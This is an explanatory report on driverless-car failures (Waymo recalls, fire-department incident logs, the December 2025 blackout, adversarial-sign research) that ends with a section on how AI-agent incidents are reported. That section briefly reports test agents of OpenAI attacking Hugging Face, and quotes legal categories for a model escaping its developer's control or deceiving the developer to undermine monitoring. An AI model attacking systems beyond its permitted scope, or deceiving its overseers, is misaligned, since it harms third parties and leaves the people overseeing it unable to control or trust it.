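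A software release in the autumn may have undone part of the June repair, or road crews may have started closing lanes in ways the June software didn't recognize. The November recall also covers Waymo's sixth-generation system, whereas the June recall covered only the fifth, so some of the cars involved may never have received the earlier repair. The first explanation would call for better regression tests, the second for more varied examples of lane closures, and the third for checking whether the repair works in a new vehicle.

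A short period without incidents is especially weak evidence that a fix worked. More cars entered closed lanes just three days after the update of 6 November. If none had, Waymo would still have learned little. There had been eight incidents in the previous 37 days, so even if the update did nothing, there was about an even chance of three days without one.

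## Failures without a crash: blocked roads, stopped cars and remote assistance

Waymo's recent recalls mostly concerned cars that kept moving when they should have stopped, but driverless cars also fail by stopping and staying where they are. When a car can't determine how to proceed, stopping is usually the safest choice for that car, but it may block the only route to a burning building. A fire can double in size in one minute, according to *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders*, a presentation by San Francisco's fire chief and other city officials (Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues, 2023).

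Crash reports miss harm that happens without a collision. If a stopped robotaxi delays an ambulance and the patient dies, nobody has to file a crash report.

### The San Francisco Fire Department's log

San Francisco's transport agencies documented at least 92 incidents between late May and December 2022 in which driverless taxis disrupted traffic, public transport or emergency crews, as Ionescu reported in *San Francisco Officials Detail Self-Driving Car ‘Mayhem’ in Letter to State* (2023). On the night of 23 September, for example, five Cruise cars blocked lanes on Mission Street. From the start of driverless service to August 2023, the city received almost 600 reports. Nicholson and colleagues thought this was probably a fraction of the total, because the companies did not disclose their own counts.

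The Fire Department's reports contain more detail. Crews had written 55 of them by 8 August 2023, according to Mission Local (2023), a local news site that published them. They used a form for "unusual occurrences" until June, when the department renamed the reports "Autonomous Vehicle Incident". Nicholson and colleagues listed five kinds of interference, which roughly fit these cases from the published reports:

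| Kind of interference | Example from 2023 |
|---|---|
| Blocking the way to an emergency | A Waymo turned in front of a fire engine that had its siren on, then stopped for about a minute |
| Blocking a fire station | A Waymo kept an engine in its station for over eight minutes while remote staff tried to release the car |
| Driving into an emergency scene | A Cruise car stopped on a fire hose, between the firefighters and their engine |
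| Hitting or nearly hitting people or equipment | A Cruise car ran over several hoses and caused thousands of dollars of damage |
| Driving unpredictably near crews | A Waymo moved aside for a fire truck, then swerved back and accelerated towards its rear bumper |

In three of the five kinds of failure, the car was moving, so a rule making cars stop more readily would not have solved the problem.

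The reports also show how slowly help arrived. One Cruise car stayed next to a fire engine at a blaze for about 30 minutes. Outside another station, a Waymo employee speaking through the car's intercom told a firefighter that neither of them could move the car. The window then closed mid-conversation, and the fire truck had to drive around the block to let the Waymo out. A human driver would probably have responded to a wave. In another case, a different firehouse had to send an ambulance because a driveway was blocked, according to Firehouse's *San Francisco Chief Irked with Robotaxis Tangling with Firefighters*.

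The log can't give a rate per mile without the companies' figures, but it does allow a very rough estimate of the rate per emergency call. The department answered about 500 calls a day in 2025. If it was nearly as busy in 2023, the roughly 50 reports it had logged that year by early August would be about one for every 2,000 calls. That is rare, but the fleets were small. Cruise's chief executive said in July 2023 that the city had room for several thousand of its cars, perhaps ten times as many as it had then.

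Cruise and Waymo both attributed some of the incidents they reviewed with the city to errors by remote advisers. Waymo also cited its training sessions, which had reached 2,500 emergency workers, including more than 900 in San Francisco's police and fire departments. City officials replied that the sessions did not address the current problems and that the cars needed better training.

In August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services, let Cruise expand its commercial service to all hours. Within days, Cruise cars froze at intersections, blocked emergency crews and were involved in a collision with a fire engine, according to the California State Assembly paper. The DMV had no formal penalty milder than suspending or revoking a permit, so it arranged for Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily. In September, two members of Congress cited the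 Fire Department's log when they asked NHTSA to collect more detailed data, according to the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin's *Bay Area Lawmakers Want Cruise and Waymo To Turn Over Safety Data* (2023).

### The power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes they also request confirmation from a remote assistant and wait for the answer before going.

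The timeline below combines a 2026 Waymo filing to the CPUC with the city's reply, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Waymo detects the first dark signals, which its cars cross without notable trouble for several hours |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
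| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual level, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | Dispatchers send out an ambulance, which a stopped Waymo then blocks, delaying it by 40 minutes |
| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for another fire, where a Waymo blocks the street for one of the units |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up the parking and recall of its cars, some of which it had begun returning to the depot at about 3:00 p.m. |
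| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives more reports of blocked roads than at any other time that day |

Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo would not disclose in early January how many cars had stalled. Waymo later told the CPUC that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes when the car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

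SFCTA, the county's transport authority, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure is the number of stops, not cars, or about two stops per car. Waymo also says some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

The cars often handled dark signals on their own. They crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, the cars would have made at least four crossings for each stop.

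The stopped cars still caused trouble while emergency calls were about 40% above average and the Fire Department's calls were 58% above average. Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. City staff identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a Waymo blocked a bus or other public transport vehicle. The SFMTA acknowledges that it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

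Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo's account mostly supports him. The company said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early days and had not adapted them to a much larger fleet.

Waymo had some warning of such problems, although it called the outage a novel challenge. In 2023, Nicholson and colleagues had listed traffic signal outages among the events for which the cars needed better communication. On 8 June 2025, during an earlier emergency, dispatchers called the hotline five times without an effective response, and the mayor had to text the company.

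After the power cut, Waymo set up an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals. Staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces these requests. Waymo also says it improved its staffing for major incidents, but at a city hearing in March 2026 it would not say by how much. It also would not commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" messages directly into its software. Dispatchers had sent two of these messages about the 5:32 p.m. fire, but a Waymo still blocked the road.

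### When every car needs help at once

Engineers call this a common-cause failure. One event disables many parts of a system at once, so a backup that could handle the failure of any one part fails too. A simple calculation, in which all the numbers are invented, illustrates the size of the effect.

Suppose that a fleet has 1,000 cars, each car asks for help once every 100 minutes on average, and each answer takes an assistant 30 seconds. The average workload is:

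*assistants busy = requests per minute × minutes per request = 10 × 0.5 = 5*

Requests sometimes bunch up by chance, so the company employs 12 assistants per shift. If requests are independent of each other, fewer than 1 in 100 has to wait with that many assistants.

Now suppose that the power fails and all 1,000 cars ask at once. The same 12 assistants can answer 24 requests a minute.

| | Cars ask independently | All cars ask at once |
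|---|---|---|
| Requests | 10 a minute | 1,000 |
| Wait with 12 assistants | Usually none | Up to 42 minutes |
| Assistants needed to answer everyone within two minutes | 12 are more than enough | 250 |

The second case requires more than 20 times as many staff because the cars fail at the same time, although the number of failures is no higher than a company might expect over a couple of hours.

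A real power cut is worse, because a car that gets an answer soon meets another dark signal. If each car meets one after every five minutes of driving, cars eventually wait about 37 minutes between drives. If cars asked for help at only one dark signal in ten, the fleet would send at most 20 requests a minute, which the 12 assistants could handle.

Having cars send fewer questions to remote staff is therefore likely to help more than hiring staff, and Waymo's blackout marking does this. But it also removes a human check when intersections are most disorderly. The 7,000 crossings are encouraging, but Waymo has not disclosed how many followed a remote confirmation.

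Stopped cars can also trap one another. Smith noticed that some robotaxis in the pictures from that Saturday were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately.

A power cut can make many cars fail at once, and so can identical software, as when several Waymos entered the same closed freeway lanes on one day. The December outage also knocked out mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). An earthquake could cut power and phone signals and block roads at the same time. Koopman argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now require proof that companies can handle an earthquake. This seems reasonable, since ordinary operation gives little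 evidence about how a fleet behaves when so much fails at once.

### What companies disclose about remote assistance

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often remote staff help their driverless vehicles. All seven refused to say, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). They said more about what remote staff may do. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, wrote that its staff can only give advice. The table combines the companies' letters with figures from the senator's report. The delay is the time a signal takes to travel one way between vehicle and assistant.

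| Company | Can remote staff drive the vehicle? | One-way delay | Location of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Not disclosed | Texas and Pennsylvania |
| May Mobility | No | 100 to 140 milliseconds, 500 at worst | Michigan |
| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph as a last resort | Not disclosed | Texas and California |
| Waymo | No, apart from a 2 mph tool for leaving a fast lane, so far used only in training | 150 milliseconds from the US, 250 from abroad | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines |
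| Zoox | No | 333 milliseconds at worst | United States |

Markey's office treats long delays and overseas staff as serious risks. A delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but the office found no research on how long a delay makes remote advice dangerous. A tenth of a second hardly matters when a stopped car is waiting for a yes-or-no answer. The waits that blocked streets in December lasted minutes, because cars sent more requests than the available staff could answer promptly.

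Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). KQED mistakenly reported 70 as the total number employed. Their shifts add up to about 11,800 hours a week, and the cars provide over 400,000 rides a week. That leaves less than two minutes of an assistant's time per ride, even if the assistants take no breaks. So assistants aren't watching every trip remotely, but they could still be answering several short questions per ride.

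Waymo wrote in its letter to the senator that a car normally gets an answer in "a matter of seconds" and that most requests resolve themselves before an assistant replies. The number of cars alone doesn't easily explain the December backlog. If 70 assistants had all been free and had taken 30 seconds per request, they could have answered one request from each of the 829 cars in about six minutes. Probably the cars kept sending new requests, or many assistants were busy elsewhere or not certified for that kind of request.

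Zoox instead monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer robotaxis available when the staff are overloaded. This keeps a backlog from growing but does not help cars already stuck in traffic.

The companies disclose very little about remote assistants' mistakes. Waymo withdraws an assistant's certification immediately after an error and requires retraining, but it declined to list crashes or near-misses in which remote assistance had played a part. Every company told the senator that its software would reject dangerous advice, but the Waymo that passed a school bus in Austin had acted on an assistant's wrong answer. Tesla allows staff to drive cars remotely because this would clear blocked roads faster, but its remote operators have also driven cars into things.

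### Traffic cones on bonnets

In 2023, activists immobilized driverless cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. This probably works because the sensors detect an object directly in front of the car and the software keeps the car from driving into it. It requires no technical skill, and one person with a stack of cones could stop several cars for the same reason.

A firefighter used the same weakness on 28 July 2023, putting a cone on a Cruise car's bonnet to keep it still after it came dangerously close to a fire truck. Cruise's representative asked the crew to remove the cone so that staff could move the car remotely, but the firefighter refused to remove it until someone arrived in person. In January 2023, another crew had smashed a Cruise car's window to stop it from advancing on them and their hoses.

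A California law passed in 2024 lets emergency workers tell companies to keep cars out of an area, and requires that remote staff be able to immobilize a car. Since 1 July 2026, companies have also had to answer their emergency hotlines within 30 seconds. A hotline that meets this standard on a normal day may still fail in a disaster if the people answering it are also dealing with hundreds of stopped cars.

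### Counting stopped cars

The size of the December failure differs between records. California's immobilization rule had not yet taken effect, but its definition shows what companies would have had to report.

| Record | What it counts | 20 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CPUC stoppage data | Stops of two minutes or more in which the car needs outside help to proceed | 1,593 |
| DMV immobilization reports | Stops in a traffic lane that end only when someone retrieves or drives the car | About 64 at most |
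| City records | Incidents at a known location that the public or city staff reported | 42 |

Of the stops, 96% ended without the car being retrieved. The other 64 ended in a retrieval, though some of those cars had already parked out of the way. KQED reports that Waymo's own crews or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and emergency workers retrieved two, but the city documented at least four cars that emergency workers had moved.

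The CPUC's definition covers far more of what went wrong, but Waymo claims confidentiality for the stoppage data in its regular reports. Waymo disclosed the December total voluntarily but says this sets no precedent. The city still doesn't know where each stop happened or how long it lasted, and has asked the CPUC to reject such confidentiality claims.

The DMV's new reports usefully require the company to state whether several of its cars were immobilized at the same time. But they would leave out most of the December stops, because the cars eventually drove on by themselves.

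Police notices of noncompliance could fill part of the gap, because California law already forbids stopping in an intersection or within 15 feet of a fire station driveway. But an officer must have time to write them. During the power cut, public transport controllers heard of more blocked vehicles than they recorded, because staff put running the service first.

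## How recorded failures compare with the expected ones

Hazard analysts, crash researchers, philosophers and security researchers made predictions about driverless cars before many were on the road. The table compares those predictions with what companies, investigators and city officials have since recorded. A failure counts as expected if an earlier list or argument named it, even in general terms. The last column rates how well the evidence supports the entry, not how dangerous the failure is.

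| Outcome | Failure | What the records show | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected and recorded | Failures in every driving function, and in parts such as doors | Disengagement reports mention all five functions, and riders have opened doors into passing cars | Strong that they happen, weak on how often |
| Expected and recorded | Harm with no broken part | Cruise's dragging crash, and Waymo's school bus and work-zone recalls | Strong |
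| Expected and recorded | Misprediction of other road users | Waymo and Zoox recalls, and the largest share of disengagements in 2022–2023 | Strong that it happens, but Apple filed most of those disengagements |
| Expected and recorded | Driving into work zones | At least 24 entries into closed freeway lanes or work zones in 2026 | Strong for Waymo |
| Expected and recorded | Human types of crash in new proportions | Driverless cars seldom hit the car ahead, but other drivers often hit them from behind | Strong for Waymo, weak for others |
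| Expected but hardly recorded | Choosing whom to harm | No disengagement category and no Waymo recall | Weak, because no form asks about it |
| Expected but hardly recorded | Doctored signs | No Waymo recall, though activists have stopped cars with traffic cones | Moderate, because tests on real cars agree |
| Recorded but little discussed beforehand | A courtesy rule overriding a stop rule | 12 citations for passing school buses | Strong on the mechanism |
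| Recorded but little discussed beforehand | Overload of remote help | A backlog of requests during one power cut, with 1,593 long stops that day | Strong, but from one company and one day |
| Recorded but little discussed beforehand | Harm after the first impact | A Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet | Strong on the mechanism, but a single case |
| Unknown | Whether most failures come from very rare situations | Several kinds of failure recur, but nobody can count the kinds that happened once | Weak |
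| Unknown | How often the ADS misses its own errors | No public count | None |

Failures in work zones were reasonably foreseeable. Boggs and colleagues listed construction among the causes of disengagements in 2020, six years before Waymo's cars began driving into closed freeway lanes. Errors in predicting the paths of surrounding objects were also foreseeable, since the 2021 hazard analysis of a robotaxi included them.

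Koopman's question, whether surprises come in a few common kinds or a great many rare ones, is harder to answer. At least some kinds recur, since chains, gates, school buses and closed lanes have each caused trouble repeatedly. Engineers can also work on a recurring failure once they recognize it. For example, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 Waymo systems, all running software older than a November 2024 release, which came six months before the filing. But recurring failures are also easier to recognize as defects, so recall filings probably over-represent them.

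### The federal comparison with a hazard list

Khan and colleagues made a similar comparison for disengagements. They set the 38 causes they had found in the 2022 and 2023 reports against the malfunctions in the robotaxi analysis. The broad functions matched, but the disengagement reports lacked three things from the theoretical list:

- whether a location error had put the car on the wrong road or in the wrong lane
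- which manoeuvre had gone wrong, such as a turn or a swerve to avoid something
- failures of conspicuity, in which the car doesn't use its signals to make other people notice it

The location and manoeuvre details are probably missing because the descriptions are brief. A safety driver who writes "localization error" may well have been in the wrong lane. The lack of conspicuity failures is more interesting, because a driver who is watching the road could easily miss that the car hasn't signalled. Khan and colleagues also started with a category for communication with other road users, but dropped it because none of the descriptions fit it.

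Some causes, such as construction zones and illegal manoeuvres by other drivers, appeared only in the disengagement reports. The hazard analysts had organized their list around the car's functions, so circumstances outside the car had no obvious place in it.

None of the 38 causes is a choice between harms. This is weak evidence, because a driver who took over in such a situation might have blamed the other road user. The investigations of crashes in Tempe, San Francisco and Santa Monica are more informative. Investigators examined whether the car had recognized a person, how fast it was going and what it did after the impact. None of these crashes resulted from a choice between hitting one person and hitting another. This supports the prediction by De Freitas and colleagues that ordinary driving competence would matter far more than dilemmas.

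Driverless cars weigh harms against each other. Waymo's software used "damage scores" to do this, but its failure in the utility pole case was a bad estimate rather than a disputed moral judgment. The public records don't include passing distances, so whether cars shift risk from one group of road users to another remains unknown.

### Failures that began as precautions

Each of the three failures that few people had discussed beforehand arose from a feature meant to make the car drive more safely or considerately. The features were the rule about making way for buses described in NHTSA's school bus filing, Waymo's requests for confirmation at dark traffic signals, and Cruise's rule about leaving the traffic lane after a collision.

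People could have foreseen at least some of these little-discussed failures. The hazard-analysis method STPA includes a guideword for a command that stops too soon, which would cover a car that stops for a school bus and then drives off. San Francisco officials had warned in 2023 about traffic signal outages. The robotaxi study covered an "emergency management system", so it may have considered what a car should do after a crash, although Khan and colleagues' summary of its malfunctions has no entry for this.

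The analysts' methods were therefore probably adequate, but they had not thought of the particular situation in which a sensible feature does harm. A list of road dangers is a poor way to find such situations. A more direct way would be to go through the car's own precautions and ask when each one would be the wrong response.

### Doctored signs on real cars

Since Eykholt and colleagues' 2018 experiment, security researchers have continued to test whether stickers or altered signs can cause a car's AI to make mistakes. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. But *SoK* (2022), a review of AI security in automated driving, found that stop-sign attacks were the most studied attacks on driving AI and that none of the studies had tested a whole driving system.

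The review then ran such tests in simulation. The attacks worked well at close range, but by then the system had usually seen the sign from further away and begun tracking it, so the car still stopped. At 10 mph, an attack could hide the sign long enough for the system to stop tracking it. The same sticker could therefore succeed or fail depending on the car's speed.

*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) also tested attacks on a complete driving system. The best existing attack fooled the recognition component more than 70% of the time, but none of the existing attacks made the car run a stop sign at normal speeds for such roads. A redesigned attack raised the violation rate by around 70% (presumably percentage points, since the rate started at zero). The earlier attacks therefore failed because they were designed to fool the recognition component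 rather than the whole system, not because whole systems are immune.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from four commercially available car models from best-selling US brands. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack method, training model and car, 28 had no effect and two worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Poor copying can't explain the difference, because the team's versions of the attacks performed about as well as the originals, or better, under the original test conditions.

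Wang and colleagues suspect that the main reason is memory. Once these cars detect a sign, they remember it until they have passed it. To hide the sign, an attack has to work at every moment when the car might detect it, whereas an attack that makes the car see a sign that isn't there needs to work only once. If an attack works with probability *p* at each of *n* independent moments, its chances are:

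*hiding a real sign = pⁿ*

*creating a false sign = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

Suppose a car checks for a sign at 20 moments. An attack that hides the sign must work at every one of them, so a 90% chance of success at each moment gives only a 12% chance overall. An attack that creates a false sign needs to work only once, so even a 10% chance at each moment gives an 88% chance overall. These numbers are only illustrative, because successive camera images are not independent. But when Wang and colleagues allowed for memory, the success rates of some attacks fell from a reported 50% to 90%, approximately, to 6.6% or less.

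Wang and colleagues' tests on commercial cars are good evidence that hiding a sign from a real car is much harder than early experiments suggested. The results are less reassuring about false signs, which the team did not test on those cars and which its analysis suggests are an easier attack. The cars also had driver-assistance systems, not the detailed maps and extra sensors of a robotaxi.

Researchers continue to study individual components, and *The Outline of Deception* (2025) reports success rates of up to 90% against sign-recognition models. *Off the Rails* (2026) targeted planners that use a neural network to turn sensor data into a planned path. On one recorded drive, a printed patch succeeded against all four planners tested. Across many drives, it reduced one planner's score by at most 3.3%, but the paper attributes this small effect to the difficulty of designing one patch for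 every scene, not to the planner's robustness. Newer driving software may not store signs in the way that protected the cars Wang and colleagues tested, so their result might not apply to it.

People have deliberately interfered with real driverless cars, using traffic cones rather than doctored signs. The general prediction that people would alter what the sensors detect was correct, although researchers had mostly studied more sophisticated attacks.

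### Failures in simulation and on the road

Simulators let engineers repeat a dangerous scene thousands of times without endangering anyone, which is why many expectations about failures now come from them. An unrealistic simulator can give engineers false confidence by missing failures that a real car would have, or raise false alarms by producing failures that a real car wouldn't. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies of differences between simulation and reality and concluded that simulated failures may transfer only partially to physical vehicles.

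Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, measured false alarms and missed failures in simulations of one scene, in which a car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on. The team built a digital copy of a Californian test track and simulated many versions of the scene, varying when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they paused. They then repeated selected versions on the track with a real car and a dummy. Of the repeated versions that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, including one in which the car hit the dummy. Of those that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track.

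The samples were probably small, since 5 out of 8 and 14 out of 15 would give exactly these percentages. If the rates held more widely, simulation would be a good way to choose what to test on a track but a poor way to rule failures out. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 simulated cases are unsafe:

| Result in simulation | Cases | Share unsafe on the track | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 10 | 62.5% | About 6 |
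| Safe | 990 | 6.7% | About 66 |

More than 90% of the cases that are unsafe on the track would have passed in simulation, because far more cases pass simulation than fail it. The true figure is probably lower, because Fremont and colleagues picked cases to represent different behaviours, not ordinary driving. But even if only a small share of the cases that pass simulation are unsafe on the track, many failures can go undiscovered.

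Results from simulated attacks on cameras appear to carry over to real vehicles especially poorly. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) compared a simulated and a physical electric vehicle and found that attackers could corrupt simulated images much more easily than real ones. The resulting failures did not correlate with those in the real world, and the simulation overestimated their number.

One remedy is to run each test in several simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) counts a failure as valid only if it appears in all three of the simulators it uses. This removes failures caused by the quirks of one simulator, but it may also discard real failures that only one simulator is good enough to reproduce. Lambertenghi and colleagues also caution that simulators can agree with each other without matching physical tests. The problem is worse with simulators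 that use generative AI to create scenes, because the car may not have caused a dangerous-looking event. *WM-Cov* (2026) proposes a way to separate real driving failures from duplicates, invalid scenes and visual glitches.

Direct comparisons with road records are limited. *LLM-based Human-like Traffic Simulation for Self-driving Tests* (2025) matched three simulated accidents to cases in NHTSA's files and concluded that its simulated failures were likely to occur in real traffic. Three chosen examples can't establish that, and the case numbers begin with 2005 and 2007, so the cases almost certainly involve human drivers.

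Parashar and Fan (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, built simulated tests from the federal crash reports. They argue that standard tests miss important circumstances. A common test of braking behind another car, for example, varies the two cars' speeds but never adds a work zone. However, their own selection left out most of the reported crashes, largely because they kept only movements their simulator could easily reproduce. They began with 2,295 crashes and had 1,911 after removing those with redacted narratives. Restricting the vehicles to going straight or turning left or right reduced the number to 235. This excluded reversing vehicles, which account for many of the crashes in the federal file.

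A simulated failure is therefore reasonable evidence that a car could fail in a certain way, but weak evidence about how often it will. Lambertenghi and colleagues make the same point about scenarios that testers select because they expose failures. They recommend running the same tests in simulation and on physical vehicles, then publishing how often each produces a failure that the other doesn't. Comparing the failures a company found in simulation with those its fleet later had would be even more useful, but companies mostly keep that data private.

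### Why an expected failure may be missing

A count of zero reports could come from low exposure, a low failure rate or failures that leave no report.

An expected failure may be missing from the records because it is rare. Cruise's cars drove more than five million miles before one of them dragged and injured a pedestrian, although the defect behind the dragging had been in their software for about two years. No earlier crash had revealed it. If a failure has not occurred in *T* miles, its true rate could be as high as about 3/*T* per mile, at 95% confidence. For Waymo's 271.3 million miles, that upper limit is about one failure every 90 million miles. The fleet was driving two million miles a week in autumn 2025, and at that pace it would encounter a failure that common about every ten months.

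An expected failure may be rare in the records because engineers prevented it. Hitting the vehicle ahead is one of the most familiar types of human crash, but Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars seldom do it. Lack of opportunity can't explain this, because a taxi spends much of its day behind other vehicles. Missing reports can't explain it either, because the federal order covers every crash in which an ADS car strikes another vehicle. It is much less clear which precaution prevents these crashes, since a computer that monitors the road constantly might avoid most of them without any special list of scenarios.

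A driverless car's failure to signal a lane change may not appear in any public record. Most of the time it causes no crash, and if another driver does hit the car, the report may describe only the impact. The absence of signalling failures from the disengagement reports is therefore almost no evidence that driverless cars signal reliably.

Finally, the cars may have avoided the conditions that would cause a failure. The flood that led to Waymo's spring 2026 recall swept away an empty car in San Antonio, according to The Washington Times (2026). The interim remedy in NHTSA's filing only keeps cars away from likely floods, so a drop in flood incidents won't show whether the cars have become better at stopping for deep water. The same applies to closed freeway lanes now that Waymo has taken its driverless cars off freeways.

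### Wrong targets or successful prevention

One reading of the table is that people worried about the wrong things. Researchers studied moral dilemmas and doctored stop signs extensively, but in the 2022 disengagement reports with a known cause, only 5 of 8,151 involved misdetecting a traffic sign at an intersection. Waymo's recalls involved failures with school buses, traffic cones, police officers, floodwater and chains, some of which are ordinary parts of driving.

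The records could instead mean that thinking about edge cases worked. Testing removes the failures it finds, so those that remain look like ones that testers neglected. If engineers had anticipated and fixed 99 of 100 dangerous situations, the public would see only the hundredth and might conclude that the engineers had prepared for the wrong ones. Engineers can also prevent failures by accident. If a car keeps a stop sign in memory after a lorry blocks the view, a sticker on the sign is less likely to make the car miss it, even if the designers never considered attackers.

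Earlier records help to show whether a failure is scarce now because engineers prevented it or because it was always rare. A failure that engineers prevented should have appeared early on and then become scarce. Missed objects and poor braking fit this pattern. Both appear in the disengagement reports from 2014 to 2018, when the cars were much less capable, and Waymo's cars now have few serious crashes that such errors would explain. Dilemmas and doctored signs are not among the causes that Boggs and colleagues listed for those years. For dilemmas in particular, rarity is therefore a more likely explanation than successful prevention, although the descriptions lack detail and could have hidden a few cases.

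The expectation that edge cases cause failures looks more accurate if edge cases include unusual combinations of ordinary things, as they do in Koopman's definition. School buses are common, for example, but it is unusual for the software to classify its own car as blocking one. Only the companies know how many other such combinations they found and fixed before release. The disengagement reports, despite their gaps, came closest to a public record of that work.

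## What public records show about failures of AI agents

Companies that build AI agents file nothing like a disengagement report or a monthly crash report. Outsiders mostly learn of an agent's failures from victims, users, security researchers and journalists, or from developers that choose to disclose them. The laws closest to the reporting duties on robotaxi companies are California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and the European Union's AI Act.

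| | Driverless cars in the US | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Manufacturers and operators that NHTSA names | Developers of the most powerful models |
| What triggers a report | A crash, often with only minor damage | In California, mainly death, injury or catastrophic risk; in the EU, a "serious incident" |
| Exposure data | California collects miles, and Waymo publishes its own | Neither law requires counts of tasks or hours of use |
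| Who writes the record | Usually the company, and the NTSB for a few crashes | The developer for official reports, and almost anyone for the rest |
| What the public sees | Individual crash reports every month | In California, an anonymized yearly summary |

### What the law requires

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Four kinds of event count:

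- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a person dies or is injured
- a catastrophic risk causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured
- a model deceives its developer to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour

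A catastrophic risk is one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to a bill analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The next month, a state official told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under California's SB 53, according to Mission Local. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, largely agreed. It found that three of the law's four categories of reportable incident did not apply and that the fourth, on deception, was doubtful. A robotaxi scraping a parked car's mirror creates a public record, but this attack by hundreds of agents did not have to be reported. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks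 California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

Even if an incident met the threshold, the public would learn little about it. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the state publishes only anonymized totals once a year, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. The first summary is due in January 2027. The law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, also requires the state to leave out of these summaries anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. A yearly total would not have shown why a Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian or why Waymo's cars passed school buses.

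SB 53 also puts no duty on a company that builds an agent from another company's model, whereas NHTSA's order covers operators as well as manufacturers. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that include incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argues that California still needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

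The EU's threshold is lower. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. These include major harm to property or the environment, as well as deaths, injuries and disruption of critical infrastructure. The Commission was due to gain powers to enforce this duty in August 2026. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), a draft of the accompanying code of practice called for the "chain of events" and a "root cause analysis". That is more than NHTSA's crash form requires, but the Act does not oblige the AI Office to publish the reports.

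### Incident databases

Volunteers and researchers have built their own records. The AI Incident Database groups public reports by incident, and the AIAAIC repository also covers controversies. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) counted 1,505 records in the AI Incident Database and 2,249 in AIAAIC, with some overlap. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, runs a monitor that draws on clusters of news articles and also includes hazards that have not yet caused harm. These collections depend on somebody making the failure public, so if an agent deletes a person's files and the owner tells nobody, these collections won't include it.

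*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* searched the two repositories for incidents involving agents, partly by using the names of 98 products, because reports do not always mention that an agent was involved. It kept 695 incidents in which an agent caused an actual failure or harm while dealing with people. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, found only 184 events with actual harm among their 487 records. The two projects define agents and incidents differently, so neither total can be taken as the number of agent failures.

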